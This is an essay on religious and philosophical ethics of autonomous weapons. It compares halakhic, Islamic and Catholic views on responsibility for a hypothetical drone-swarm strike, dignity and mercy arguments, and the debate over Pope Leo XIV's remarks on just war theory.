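Catholic moralists distinguish two ways of helping someone do wrong. Formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention, is always a sin. Material cooperation, in which the helper contributes without sharing that intention, can be permissible if the contribution is not wrong in itself and the helper has a serious enough reason. The closer the help is to the deed, and the more the deed depends on it, the stronger the reason must be.

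Fear of losing one's job does not always excuse helping someone do wrong. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the view that a servant who carries a ladder so that his master can climb through a window to rape a woman commits no mortal sin if he acts from fear of dismissal or angry looks.

An engineer who writes targeting software so that a government can kill civilians and blame the machine cooperates formally in the killing. One who builds it for lawful defence, knowing that some buyers will misuse it, cooperates materially and needs a serious reason to continue. If she hides a test showing that the software mistakes buses for troop carriers, she does wrong herself, whatever the buyer intends.

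A data labeller may earn a few cents an image for drawing boxes around trucks, without knowing what the boxes are for. If he could not have found out, his ignorance excuses him. If he learns the purpose, his contribution to any later misuse is still remote, and his need for the wage will often justify it. His contribution would be harder to justify if his employer told him to mark every pickup carrying men as "military", since he would know that many of those labels were false.

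The doctrine of cooperation does not cover the commander, because he is the principal in the launch, but Aquinas's account of accidental killing does. On this account, someone who causes a death while doing something lawful is guilty if he was careless, but not if he took due care. Aquinas also holds that bad consequences make an act worse if the agent foresaw them or if they usually follow from such acts, but not if they are accidental and rare.

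The doctrine of cooperation applies only when the principal does wrong. If the commander did nothing wrong, the engineer and the labeller cannot be guilty of cooperation, though they may be guilty of faults of their own.

### The wedding convoy

Suppose an army is fighting insurgents in its own country. According to intelligence reports, a supply column will use a mountain road that afternoon, and a commander who has studied the drones' test results lawfully launches twenty of them to find and destroy it. Eleven cars on their way to a wedding come along the road close together, with men firing rifles into the air. The swarm classifies them as a military convoy and destroys them, killing fourteen people. To keep the comparison simple, suppose also that each system of law fully protects the victims.

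| | Halakha | Islamic law | Catholic moral theology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's guilt | A matter for Heaven | No guilt of murder, but he may owe expiation | None if he took due care |
| Punishment | No execution or exile | No retaliation | A matter for the state |
| Payment to the families | None from the commander | Blood money, even without fault | Only if someone was at fault |
| Engineer and labeller | Indirect causes, answerable mainly to Heaven | Liable only for their own wrongdoing | Guilty only of their own faults |

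The halakhic verdict depends on a rule in Maimonides' *Mishneh Torah, Murderer and the Preservation of Life* (Sefaria), about a man who tries to kill one person and kills another. He is exempt from execution and payment, and he is not admitted to the biblical cities of refuge, where accidental killers went into exile. The verdict is surprisingly lenient, and some rabbis would reject its application of a peacetime rule to war.

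Classical Islamic law has a closer parallel in the archer who shoots at what he takes for an enemy or an animal and kills someone he had no right to kill. Verse 4:92 of the Qur'an requires blood money for the family of a believer killed by mistake, unless they forgo it, and the killer must also perform an act of expiation, which today means fasting for two months. The killer's kin normally share the payment. When the killer was a soldier, Hanafi jurists instead charged the men on the same military pay register, so here the commander's fellow soldiers would pay. If the swarm counts as an independent cause, the commander is more like the man who dug the well. He would be liable only if he had acted wrongfully, and under Hanafi law he would not have to fast.

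Early Muslim historians describe a similar payment. When the general Khalid ibn al-Walid killed men of the Jadhima tribe who had tried to declare their conversion to Islam, Muhammad disowned the act and sent his cousin Ali to compensate the tribe, but Khalid went on commanding troops.

A Catholic confessor would tell a careful commander that he had not sinned. Moralists generally tie the duty of restitution to fault, so the families of the dead would have no claim on him. The medieval Church was less ready to excuse such a man. After the Battle of Hastings in 1066, Norman bishops gave William's soldiers a year's penance for each man they knew they had killed. Archers could not know how many they had killed, so the bishops had them do penance for three Lents.

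The sharpest disagreement is over payment. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* warns that intent or negligence is very hard to prove when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, and that this deprives victims of justice and weakens deterrence. Blood money addresses part of this problem because the victims' families need not prove that anyone was at fault.

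This advantage depends on who the victims are. The same verse requires no blood money for a believer killed among a people at war with the Muslims, and classical jurists gave enemy foreigners even less protection. Maimonides rules that the court does not execute someone for killing a gentile. If the convoy had been across the border, families relying on the classical rules might have received nothing. Catholic teaching on guilt does not vary with the victim's nationality or religion.

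The systems agree much more closely if the commander knew that the swarm mistook one civilian convoy in five for a military one. Aquinas would count the deaths against him because he foresaw them. A Muslim judge could add a discretionary punishment to the blood money. The rabbis who held a man liable for handing a child a flame would have grounds to hold the commander liable too, and under Maimonides' rules a king could punish him.

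### Whether commanders close the gap

Many writers think there is no responsibility gap, because the commander knowingly takes the risk. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to decide who is responsible. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) disputes the claim that mistakes in war will always leave such gaps, with or without AI.

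Sparrow replies that a commander who accepts a risk has not chosen these particular deaths. This is true, but it supports his argument less than he needs. If nobody can foresee a weapon's behaviour well enough to justify launching it, we can blame the commander for launching it. If the launch was justified and a rare mistake followed, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as when a careful driver hits a child who runs into the road. Sparrow allows for such accidents in war. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame, and in *Robots and respect* (2016) he accepts that there is an ethical case for some autonomous targeting.

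The defence works only if the commander knows the risk. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that one commander cannot represent everyone who shares responsibility for an autonomous weapon. In the convoy case, the engineer might know that the software misreads closely spaced cars, and a local officer might know that weddings use that road on Fridays. If nobody knows both, each can honestly say that the deaths were unforeseeable. This gap in responsibility is more likely to arise than the one in Sparrow's example, where a robot has its own reasons for killing prisoners. The only way to close it is to make someone responsible for combining the information before launch, which is one reason Leo XIV's demand for a traceable chain of responsibility matters.

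In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that a person accept blame in advance for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of high office. Religious law supports part of this proposal, since people can agree beforehand to pay for harm they did not cause. Muslim jurists let one person stand surety for another's debt but not for another's punishment, and under Deuteronomy each person shall die only for his own sin. An officer could therefore promise to compensate the victims' families, face them and resign, but the promise could not make him guilty of something he had no way to prevent.

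### When everyone is a little guilty

Religious accounts of responsibility may have the opposite fault, spreading guilt so widely that nobody is punished. Halakha leaves the punishment of many indirect killers to Heaven, and the doctrine of cooperation can implicate the labeller and even the taxpayer. A general on trial could point to hundreds of other people who contributed, and each of them could say their part was tiny.

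The traditions have ways to rank the people involved. Aquinas says that the person who gave the order owes restitution first, then the person who carried it out, then the others. The *Majalla* puts the direct agent ahead of the indirect one. Neither rule lets a commander escape responsibility by blaming a labeller. One person's guilt also does not reduce another's, so the engineer's negligence does not make the commander less guilty.

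Enforcement is the harder problem. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that the law on who is responsible when autonomous weapons kill the wrong person has not caught up with systems already in the field. The government that launches a swarm usually also decides whether to prosecute anyone for what the swarm does. Maimonides relied on the king to punish people who kill through others, but it was King David who ordered Uriah's death. Only a prophet accused David, and some rabbis in the Talmud defended him, arguing that Uriah had rebelled by calling his general "my lord" in front of the king.

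## Human dignity and mercy: whether death by machine wrongs the victim

Some writers hold that being killed by a machine's choice wrongs the victim, even if the weapon hits the right person and the law permits the attack. If they are right, enemy soldiers can be wronged in this way as well as civilians, and no later trial or payment can make up for it. The claim rests on two arguments, one about dignity and one about mercy. Campaigners often treat them as one, although they have different weaknesses.

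### The dignity argument

Jews and Christians trace human dignity to the book of Genesis, where God makes human beings in his own image. According to Indian Catholic Matters' *Ten Takeaways from Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV holds that nobody earns this dignity and no system measures or grants it. The rabbis of the Mishnah reasoned from Genesis when they warned witnesses in capital trials that a man who strikes many coins from one die makes them all alike, but God stamps everyone with the die of Adam and no two people are the same.

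A weapon that matches people against a target profile treats everyone who fits it alike. In their editorial for the Caritas in Veritate Foundation, Abi Ghanem and Saldi object that for a machine a person is "only a set of numbers", interchangeable with any other. In *Machines must never decide over life and death*, Nass (2026) argues that a machine with no understanding of human dignity should never hold the power to kill.

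Genesis gives God's image in humans as the reason for putting murderers to death, so bearing that image does not protect a person from every killing. The religious argument must therefore be about the manner of a killing. Deuteronomy offers a precedent by requiring that an executed criminal be buried the same day. The Talmud explains this with a parable about twin brothers, one of whom became a king and the other a bandit. The king had the bandit hanged, and everyone who passed said that the king was hanging there. Even after a just execution, leaving the body on display insults the God whose image the criminal bore.

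The South African lawyer Christof Heyns (2013) gave the argument a secular form in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. He asked whether it would still be wrong to let robots decide whom to kill, even enemy fighters, if they followed the laws of war and saved lives overall. He thought a person must make that decision and take responsibility for each life lost. Otherwise, he argued, armies would be treating people as vermin, a comparison he borrowed from Sparrow, and the robots would resemble a mechanised pesticide.

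In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) later based this on the right to dignity, which the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights states explicitly. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes a related argument by Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who follow Kant in holding that nobody may treat a rational being as a mere object.

In both forms, the claim is that even an accurate and lawful killing wrongs its victim if no person considered that victim's life. A person can be wronged without ending up worse off, so the claim can hold even though a soldier's shot would also have killed the victim. Suppose a court convicts a thief by tossing a coin, and he happens to be guilty. The verdict is correct, but the court owed him a hearing. Heyns uses the example of mandatory death sentences, which many lawyers reject because the legislature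 has condemned everyone who meets certain criteria before any judge has looked at the case.

However, an enemy soldier is not on trial, and armies may attack him simply for belonging to the other side's forces, so it is unclear why anyone would owe him individual consideration. Heyns answers that a person who loses the law's protection against attack keeps his other rights, including dignity. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* similarly criticises campaigners who concentrate on civilians for implying that machines may freely kill soldiers. Both are right that soldiers have dignity, but neither establishes how much thought an attacker must give each one, and the religious version of the argument leaves this open too.

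### The mercy argument

A soldier who may lawfully kill an enemy may also let him live. Heyns describes two barriers that an attack normally has to pass: it must be legal, and a person must think it warranted in that particular case. An autonomous weapon removes the second barrier. Heyns gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a crippled American bomber in December 1943 and escorted it to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross.

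Augustine urged restraint of this kind on the general Boniface. He wrote that Boniface should kill an enemy in battle because he had to, not because he wanted to, and should show mercy to the defeated or captured, especially when they no longer threatened the peace. In another letter he pleaded with Marcellinus, a Roman official, on behalf of members of a rival Christian movement who had confessed to killing one priest and maiming another. He wanted them punished without being killed or maimed, though the law allowed those penalties.

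In classical Islamic law, an individual Muslim can grant an enemy *aman*, a pledge of safety that binds the whole army. When Muhammad took Mecca, his cousin Umm Hani sheltered a man whom her brother Ali wanted to kill, and Muhammad upheld her promise. The caliph Umar is said to have threatened to execute any soldier who told a fleeing enemy not to be afraid and then killed him.

The armies in the *Mahabharata*, the Hindu epic that contains the Bhagavad Gita, agree before the battle not to strike anyone who is unarmed, retreating or already fighting someone else. The heroes repeatedly break these rules. Late in the war, the wheel of Karna's chariot sinks into the ground, and he asks Arjuna to wait while he frees it. Krishna reminds Karna of the cruelties Karna himself has committed, and Arjuna kills Karna.

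Much of this is duty rather than generosity. A weapon could be programmed with the epic's rule about retreating enemies, and might follow it more reliably than Arjuna did. The argument depends on cases where someone spares a person without having to, as Umm Hani and Stigler did. Such mercy also has drawbacks. The bomber crew Stigler spared could have returned to attack German cities, and soldiers may find it easier to spare men who look like themselves.

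### Four hard cases

Gunners who shell a trench ten miles away never see the men they kill, and nobody on their side knows who those men are. If considering a victim's life means thinking about that individual, the shelling wrongs everyone in the trench. If it is enough that a responsible person thought about the attack and the people it would kill, the gunners' commander may have done so, but so may a commander who sends an autonomous drone against the same trench.

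Heyns accepts the looser standard. He wants human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, though not necessarily before every shot, and he thinks weapons under meaningful human control need not violate anyone's dignity. The gunners cannot see a man throw down his rifle, so they cannot respond with mercy. Heyns concedes that many targets in modern war have no real chance of appealing to anyone's humanity, but he values the fact that the hope of doing so has never been completely excluded.

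A sniper who hates his target raises the opposite difficulty for the argument that dignity requires a person to consider the victim's life. He watches an enemy officer for an hour, notices that the man limps and shares his cigarettes, and then shoots him, lawfully and with pleasure. If any consideration is enough, the officer's dignity has not been violated, but if the consideration must be respectful, the sniper wrongs him, perhaps more than killing him by machine would, since a machine feels no contempt. The argument holds only if a human decision is necessary for respect but does not guarantee it. That position is reasonable, but it means that replacing the sniper with a machine would not obviously make the officer's death worse.

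The sniper could still relent. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, once saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. He did not shoot, partly because a man in that state looked to him like a fellow creature rather than a Fascist. Nobody could have listed this in advance as a reason not to shoot.

A machine programmed to accept surrender partly answers the mercy argument. Soldiers who surrender have a legal right to their lives, so an army that builds such a machine is obeying the law rather than showing mercy. Russian soldiers have already surrendered to Ukrainian drones, though people were flying the drones. A machine presumably could not give *aman*, the pledge of safety, since jurists required a sane person to give it. A commander could make the pledge beforehand and have the drone announce it, and the army would then have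 to honour it.

In a paper reprinted by the Caritas in Veritate Foundation, the Holy See's diplomats describe empathy as being personally moved by another's misery, and they deny that programmed responses to suffering qualify. They are probably right, but a man with his hands up needs the drone to hold its fire, whether or not it feels empathy. The more likely problem is that the machine would spare only the people its makers had decided to spare.

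Recent AI models can respond to details that nobody listed in advance, so a future weapon might hold its fire for the soldier Orwell chose not to shoot. But an army would have to want a weapon that spares lawful targets for reasons its commander never approved. Heyns suspects that the arms market will favour machines that use all the force the law allows.

The arguments do not apply to a machine that attacks only equipment, if nobody is inside or nearby. Heyns expressly limits his argument to force against human beings. The American naval engineer John Canning proposed in 2006 that machines should target other machines and leave people to target people. This works for missiles and empty radar stations. But a tank usually has a crew, and a weapon designed to attack only rifles would kill the people carrying them.

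Even so, the distinction has some value for the crew. Crew members who know that a weapon targets tanks can climb out and run, and it will not target them if it works as designed. A soldier cannot escape this way from a weapon that targets the shape and heat of a human body.

### Whether human killers are any better

Killing people with bullets and bombs does not respect their dignity either. Heyns replies that his objection concerns who decides to kill, since the same rocket may do the same damage whether a human or a machine makes the decision. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* gives the example of a derelict building full of diseased rats. Most people would happily send in a robot to exterminate the rats, but would balk at sending one to kill human beings, however accurate it was. Using a robot to kill people suggests that they are not worth anyone's attention.

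This explains why death by machine seems worse than death by bullet, but killing by older methods can show the same contempt. An army that scatters mines across a valley gives no more thought to the people who will step on them than an army that deploys autonomous weapons gives to its targets. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, accepts that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity but finds that they "are not unique in this respect". She supports a ban but advises campaigners not to base their case on dignity alone.

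Soldiers also massacre people, and Heyns agreed with Arkin that robots would not typically act from revenge or panic. The freedom that lets a soldier spare a lawful target also lets him murder a prisoner, so mercy counts in favour of human killers only if they put that freedom to good use often enough. This is hard to establish because armies do not record whom their soldiers chose to spare. Unlike fully autonomous weapons, those that warn soldiers or lock the trigger would at least keep the chance of mercy when a person has time to decide.

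The people at risk may prefer fewer deaths. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* describes a hypothetical officer in a just war who must capture a position. The only available soldiers will probably attack civilians, whereas an advanced autonomous weapon would reliably avoid them. The paper argues that the officer may use the weapon, and must use it if taking the position would also prevent mass atrocities. It adds that an officer who also has a well-disciplined company should still choose the weapon if it is more accurate.

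The paper grants that such a weapon may express contempt for enemy soldiers, but ranks this contempt below the failure to protect civilians, because a wrongful attack destroys a civilian's ability to lead a life of their own and contempt by itself does not. The ranking seems right in this example, though someone who believes in the image of God may dislike ranking affronts to dignity at all. The civilians bear that image too, and the enemy soldiers were liable to attack in any case.

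In a report to the United Nations (2014) on killing in general, Heyns opposed weighing lives by number because he considered the value of life "ultimately unquantifiable". He also cited a 2006 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. The court relied partly on the passengers' dignity, even though shooting down the plane might have saved people on the ground. But in that case the state would have been choosing to kill innocent passengers, whereas an officer who picks the more accurate weapon is trying to kill fewer innocent people. The ruling therefore gives little support for sending the undisciplined company.

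Heyns adds that the living are affected too, because a world in which machines hold the power of life and death offers less hope of mercy. Villagers might well share this concern. But if they would still choose the accurate weapon over frightened or vengeful soldiers, it is hard to argue that their dignity requires using soldiers instead. Enemy troops might make the same choice if the weapon reliably accepted surrender.

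### How much killing the arguments condemn

If attackers must consider each victim as an individual, the dignity argument rules out most modern killing at a distance, including ordinary artillery fire. Some believers would accept that conclusion. The Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops in the 1960s, condemned the destruction of whole cities as a crime against God and humanity, but it did not forbid armies to shell trenches. A church that permits this cannot consistently use this version of the argument to condemn only autonomous weapons.

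The looser standard is easier to defend. It requires someone to judge, from knowledge of the place and the people likely to be there, that this attack is worth the lives it will take. A commander can meet it when sending an autonomous weapon against a trench that scouts have just observed, but not when releasing one to hunt for armed men across a province for three days. Laying mines on a path that farmers use also fails the standard. Autonomy makes it easier to kill without this judgment, because the weapon can keep finding new victims long after anyone has considered who they might be.

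The mercy argument depends more on what the machine replaces. Gunners who cannot see the enemy have few chances to spare anyone, so an army that replaced its howitzers with autonomous drones would lose few opportunities for mercy. It would lose many more by replacing the soldiers at a checkpoint, who can see a driver's face and still decide not to shoot.

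## Last resort and the dispute over just war theory

Autonomous weapons may also affect whether a war starts. Just war theory allows a government to fight only as a last resort. In paragraph 197 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV cites the Holy See's view that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible" because they are easy to deploy, and he concludes that this violates the principle of last resort. But five paragraphs earlier, he calls just war theory "outdated". Catholics have argued since May 2026 about how he can hold both positions.

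### The lowered threshold

Leo states the argument in two sentences. Written out in full, it has five steps:

1. A government may go to war only when nothing else will stop the wrong.
2. Governments hold back from war partly because their own soldiers' deaths cost them public support.
3. Autonomous weapons let a government fight with fewer of its own soldiers at risk.
4. So a government that has such weapons will sometimes go to war while other means remain.
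5. Nobody should acquire weapons that make unjust wars more likely in this way, at least without strict safeguards.

The argument depends on its fifth step, which is not in paragraph 197. A government violates the principle of last resort by fighting too soon, not by owning a cheap way to fight. Catholic moralists have a principle that could supply the missing step, the duty to avoid "near occasions of sin", or situations in which a person will probably do wrong. For example, a man who drinks too much should not take a job in a bar. But a person may accept the risk if he has a serious reason and takes precautions, and a country that fears invasion has such a reason. This may be why Leo then demands "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on AI in warfare and does not say that armies must give it up.

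Some of Leo's critics accept the prediction in the fourth step. The Daily Signal's *Pope Leo, AI, and Just War Theory* (2026) defends the traditional theory. It predicts that AI will reduce the risk to soldiers and civilians if armies use it wisely, but warns that foolish use may make war "faster, easier, less accountable, and less human".

### What drones have shown

Remotely piloted drones already keep the pilot out of danger, so their record is the closest we have to a test of the argument. Some of it supports Leo. Since the early 2000s the United States has carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, where few politicians in Washington would have backed an invasion. In 2011, during NATO's air campaign in Libya, the Obama administration told Congress that it could continue past the sixty-day limit that American law sets on unauthorised hostilities, partly because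 American forces were in little danger. The law was meant to make presidents seek consent for wars, but the administration's reading implied that it largely did not apply when the people likely to die were not American.

But the wish to avoid casualties shaped wars before armed drones existed. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 with crewed aircraft, mostly flying high, and lost nobody in combat. Other governments start wars that they know will be bloody. Russia has accepted enormous losses in Ukraine, and casualties are less of a restraint on a government that can control the news about its dead, so drones would do less to lower its threshold for war. Drones can also make a crisis easier to contain. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that about 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of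 an unmanned aircraft. Holding back would have been much harder if Iran had killed a crew.

Armed drones have spread from fewer than ten countries in 2010 to more than forty, and over sixty-five non-state armed groups have some kind of drone, according to the ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026). We cannot conclude from these figures that drones cause wars, since countries that expect to fight also buy weapons. The article argues that when only one side can kill without endangering its soldiers, only that side loses the "moral sobriety" of going to war. An enemy who can fire missiles at cities restores some of that sobriety, because machines at the front do not protect civilians at home.

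The record therefore supports a narrower claim than Leo's. Weapons that protect their users seem to make limited campaigns against weak opponents easier to start and sustain, but nobody has shown that they make major wars more common. Autonomy would probably strengthen the effect on small campaigns, because a piloted drone needs a crew and a data link for every flight. Without those requirements, the same number of staff could sustain many more operations.

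Distance may also change how leaders think about war. *Antiqua et Nova* quotes Pope Francis's remark, reproduced in Aleteia's *AI weapons should never be used in war says Vatican* (2026), that remote control has led to a "cold and detached approach" to war's tragedy. Drone crews are a partial exception, since some watch a man for days before they kill him and suffer for it afterwards, but fully autonomous weapons would remove these crews, who see the most.

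### Protecting one's own soldiers

One reply is that a government ought to protect its soldiers. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that if a war is just and drones would do the job as well, commanders have a duty to use them, because nobody may order another person to run a risk that serves no good purpose. Religious sources support the general idea. The Catechism of the Catholic Church says that defence can be a grave duty for someone responsible for the lives of others, and those others include soldiers. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, adds that a commander who avoids AI to stay morally safe may also have "dirty hands" if a well-constrained system would have spared civilians or friendly troops.

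The argument that soldiers' deaths keep governments from going to war seems to depend on soldiers continuing to die. It would also count against body armour and field hospitals. Leo's defenders can answer that governments could find a better restraint. A legislature could require a vote before any use of lethal force abroad, whether by soldiers or machines, which would have covered Libya. In deciding how to vote, it could count the deaths it expects on both sides.

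The answer is a good one, but it implies that the lowered threshold has little to do with human control. A remotely piloted drone with a person choosing every target protects its owner's soldiers about as well as an autonomous one. Someone worried about wars being too easy to start should want stricter rules for starting them, since requiring a human to approve each shot would help little.

A high threshold for using force can also do harm. In an interview with katolsk.no (2026), a Norwegian Catholic website, Gregory Reichberg, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, recalls that no country wanted to risk its own personnel to stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994. He calls the threshold "simply too high" and asks what might have happened if AI-enabled autonomous weapons had been available. The history supports his premise. After Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers,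 Belgium withdrew its contingent and the UN cut its force to a few hundred. But Rwanda is a weak case for autonomous weapons. The victims needed soldiers willing to shield them in person, because many of the killers were militiamen and neighbours with machetes who dressed like their victims and stood among them.

### "Outdated"

Leo writes in paragraph 192 that just war theory has "all too often been used to justify any kind of war" and is now outdated, though he upholds the right to self-defense "in the strictest sense". He adds that humanity has better ways of resolving conflicts, such as dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness.

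His footnote points to paragraph 258 of *Fratelli Tutti*, Pope Francis's 2020 encyclical on human fraternity. Francis wrote that it had become "very difficult" to call a war just by criteria worked out centuries ago. In a note to the encyclical, he wrote that "we no longer uphold" Augustine's idea of just war. *Pope Francis and the Problem of War in Fratelli Tutti* (2020), published in Providence, an American journal of Christianity and foreign policy, argues that the note is puzzling because Augustine never worked out rational criteria for war. Aquinas and later writers did most of that. Christiansen (2020), in *Fratelli Tutti and the Responsibility to Protect*, compared Francis's position to the Church's view of the death penalty in the 1980s, when it accepted executions in principle but thought modern conditions had made them practically impossible to justify.

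The doubts are older than Francis. Reichberg cites Pius XII, who said in his Christmas message of 1944 that war was out of date as a means of solving international conflicts, and John XXIII, who gave modern weapons as the reason in 1963. In *Catholic Social Teaching on War and Peace*, Winright (2024) quotes Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, describing the concept of just war as "under review".

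Leo's sentence attracted so much attention because of the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Leo said that God is never on the side of those who once wielded the sword and now drop bombs. Vice President JD Vance replied that the pope should be "careful" about his theology, given the Church's long tradition of just war (Roberts, 2026, *Pope moves to clarify when wars are justified*). Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, also appealed to the theory. Winright (2026) argues in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?* that neither Vance nor Johnson attended to its principles, and that Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, did not pretend to follow them. Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington applied the theory's criteria and found that the war did not meet them.

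Leo himself kept using those criteria. Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* (2026) quotes him telling reporters on 6 June, less than two weeks after publishing the encyclical, that "in Iran, the criteria for a just war are not present". Yet Roberts also quotes him as saying, within days of publication, that the notion of a just war "no longer applies".

### How theologians read paragraph 192

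Word on Fire, an American Catholic ministry, regards the sentence as a distinct departure from both Church history and the pope's own Augustinian order. It worries that the main candidates to replace the theory are utilitarianism, which judges a war by its results, and "realism", which holds that morality does not apply to war. In 2022 the Catholic writer George Weigel made a deeper objection to Francis, which Commonweal quotes. He argued that just war reasoning rests on natural moral law, and that new technology can change what that law implies but cannot make it untrue.

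Other writers welcome a break with just war theory. Uren (2026), in *Why 'just war' has given way to total war*, argues that the traditional idea collapses when whole nations fight and civilians become targets. But an army that targets civilians does what the theory most clearly forbids, and a rule does not become obsolete because more people break it. Winright recalls that the Jesuit John Courtney Murray gave the same answer about the Second World War, noting that the Ten Commandments remain binding however often people violate them.

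A gentler reading treats paragraph 192 as a development of just war theory. Catholic Outlook's *The “Just War” and the Recent Popes* says the Church still recognises self-defence but has stopped lending war "the comfort of an adjective". Anna Rowlands, a theologian at Durham University who helped present the encyclical at the Vatican, told Catholic News Service that recent popes had not rejected the theory but had asked how well it works, since people can use it to resort to force too quickly. Leo wants something like "just war theory plus". Catholics would still use the old criteria, as the American bishops did on Iran, but would also have to ask newer questions, such as whether anyone can trace who made a decision and whether that person had time to judge.

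On a third interpretation, Leo is rebuking people who misuse the theory. Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago said the pope was concerned with how world leaders had used it to justify going to war, according to Arab News' *Spurning just war, Pope Leo ends Catholic ‘permission slip’ for conflicts*. The philosopher Edward Feser thinks Leo rejects only uses of the theory that would allow war for purposes other than strict defence. Reichberg agrees that the outdated idea is the "war of choice", a nineteenth-century practice in which states fought to settle disputes. Reichberg once told an archbishop that Ukraine was waging a just war against Russia, and the archbishop answered, "That's not war, that's defense." Much of the dispute may be about whether the word "war" includes defence.

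Feser and Reichberg's reading fits the text best. Leo relies on last resort in paragraph 197, insists in paragraph 199 that attackers must not confuse combatants with non-combatants, and refers to proportionality in paragraph 203. In August he praised military service as a "noble mission", according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo defends military service as a ‘noble mission’*, which a pacifist would be unlikely to do. But "outdated" is an odd word for a theory that people have merely abused. "Self-defense in the strictest sense" may also exclude more than wars of choice, and it is unclear whether the phrase covers rescuing foreigners from a massacre. Christiansen asked the same question about *Fratelli Tutti*, and in 2000 John Paul II called it "legitimate and even obligatory" to disarm an aggressor who threatens a civilian population when other efforts have failed.

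The question was still open in late 2026. Leo discussed the encyclical with 178 cardinals in June, and war was among the most closely watched topics. In September, *With Pope Leo leading, peace teaching is eclipsing just war tradition* (McElroy, 2026) described peacebuilding and nonviolence as moving to the centre of Catholic teaching. In November, *Is the Catholic Church’s just-war theory obsolete?* (Mathis, 2026) reported that the Church was reviewing the doctrine and that there was talk of a "successor theory".

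### Believers who favour military AI

*A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI* (Albert, 2026) gives the fullest Catholic defence of military AI. Craig Douglas Albert, who directs graduate programmes in intelligence and security studies at Augusta University in Georgia, shares Leo's belief that every person bears the image of God. He argues that aggressors will go on waging war whatever tools for peace exist, and that some will use AI without scruple. If democracies hold back, he argues, they leave the vulnerable people Leo wants to protect at the mercy of those aggressors. AI could also reduce the harm of fighting. It might identify targets more accurately, detect civilians gathered around them, or allow an army to use a small strike instead of a large one.

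Albert accepts Leo's rule that no machine may make a lethal decision, and he would never allow fully autonomous weapons. He wants five guardrails written into law:

- meaningful human control
- auditability and accountability
- rigorous testing
- legal review
- democratic oversight

Congress would fund military AI only if the Pentagon showed that it met these requirements, and allies would have to adopt similar standards before joining American purchases, intelligence sharing and operations. Albert acknowledges that practice falls far short. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them, and reports of a revised targeting doctrine suggest that the Pentagon is moving from having humans initiate actions to having them monitor actions that AI initiates. He also concedes that there is too little evidence that AI reduces civilian deaths,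 and that the wars in Gaza and Iran support the pope's warning.

The argument about adversaries is the hardest part of Albert's case to limit. If an enemy's unrestrained use of AI obliges democracies to arm themselves with it, an enemy that dispenses with human approval and fights faster seems to oblige them to dispense with it too. Albert needs a reason to keep human approval, and harm reduction cannot provide one once the slower army is losing. He does have a reason in his belief, shared with Leo, that machines should not make lethal decisions at all. His guardrails therefore depend on the encyclical more than his strategic reasoning does.

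American evangelicals addressed the subject earlier, in 2019, when the Southern Baptist Convention's public policy commission published a statement of principles on AI signed by dozens of evangelical leaders. Its article on war says that love of neighbour and the principles of just war should govern military AI, and that the technology may save lives and protect non-combatants. It requires human "oversight or review" of lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables, and denies that anyone can delegate moral culpability to a machine. This is more permissive than Leo's rule, because a supervisor who watches a machine select and attack targets, and could stop it, might satisfy the statement while leaving the decision to the machine.

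The argument from the duty to defend the innocent also rests on love of neighbour. The Methodist theologian Paul Ramsey asked what the Good Samaritan should have done if he had arrived while the robbers were still beating their victim. Ramsey thought love might then require force, and Maimonides' law of the pursuer places a similar duty on anyone who sees an attempted murder. If a machine would stop the robbers with less danger to the victim, a believer who refused to use it would have to explain why.

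Ukraine is the clearest modern case of war as a last resort. CFR's *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* endorses Leo's criticism of just war theory, yet describes Ukraine's use of AI with autonomous weapons as legitimate defence against aggression. The concern that such weapons lower the threshold for war is no reason to object to Ukraine's use of them, because Russia started the war and Ukraine was already fighting as a last resort. Objections about judgment, certainty and responsibility still apply to particular weapons. Another concern is that buyers with weaker reasons to fight will later want the designs Ukraine has tested.

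### Religious pacifism

For pacifists, human control does not make killing acceptable. Quakers told King Charles II in 1660 that they rejected all wars and fighting with weapons "for any end, or under any pretence whatsoever". Mennonites believe that Jesus's command to love enemies forbids his followers to kill them. In their view, a soldier who studies an enemy's face and thinks carefully before firing breaks that command as surely as someone who launches a drone. The early Buddhist discourse about the soldier reborn in hell likewise makes no exception for a conscientious operator.

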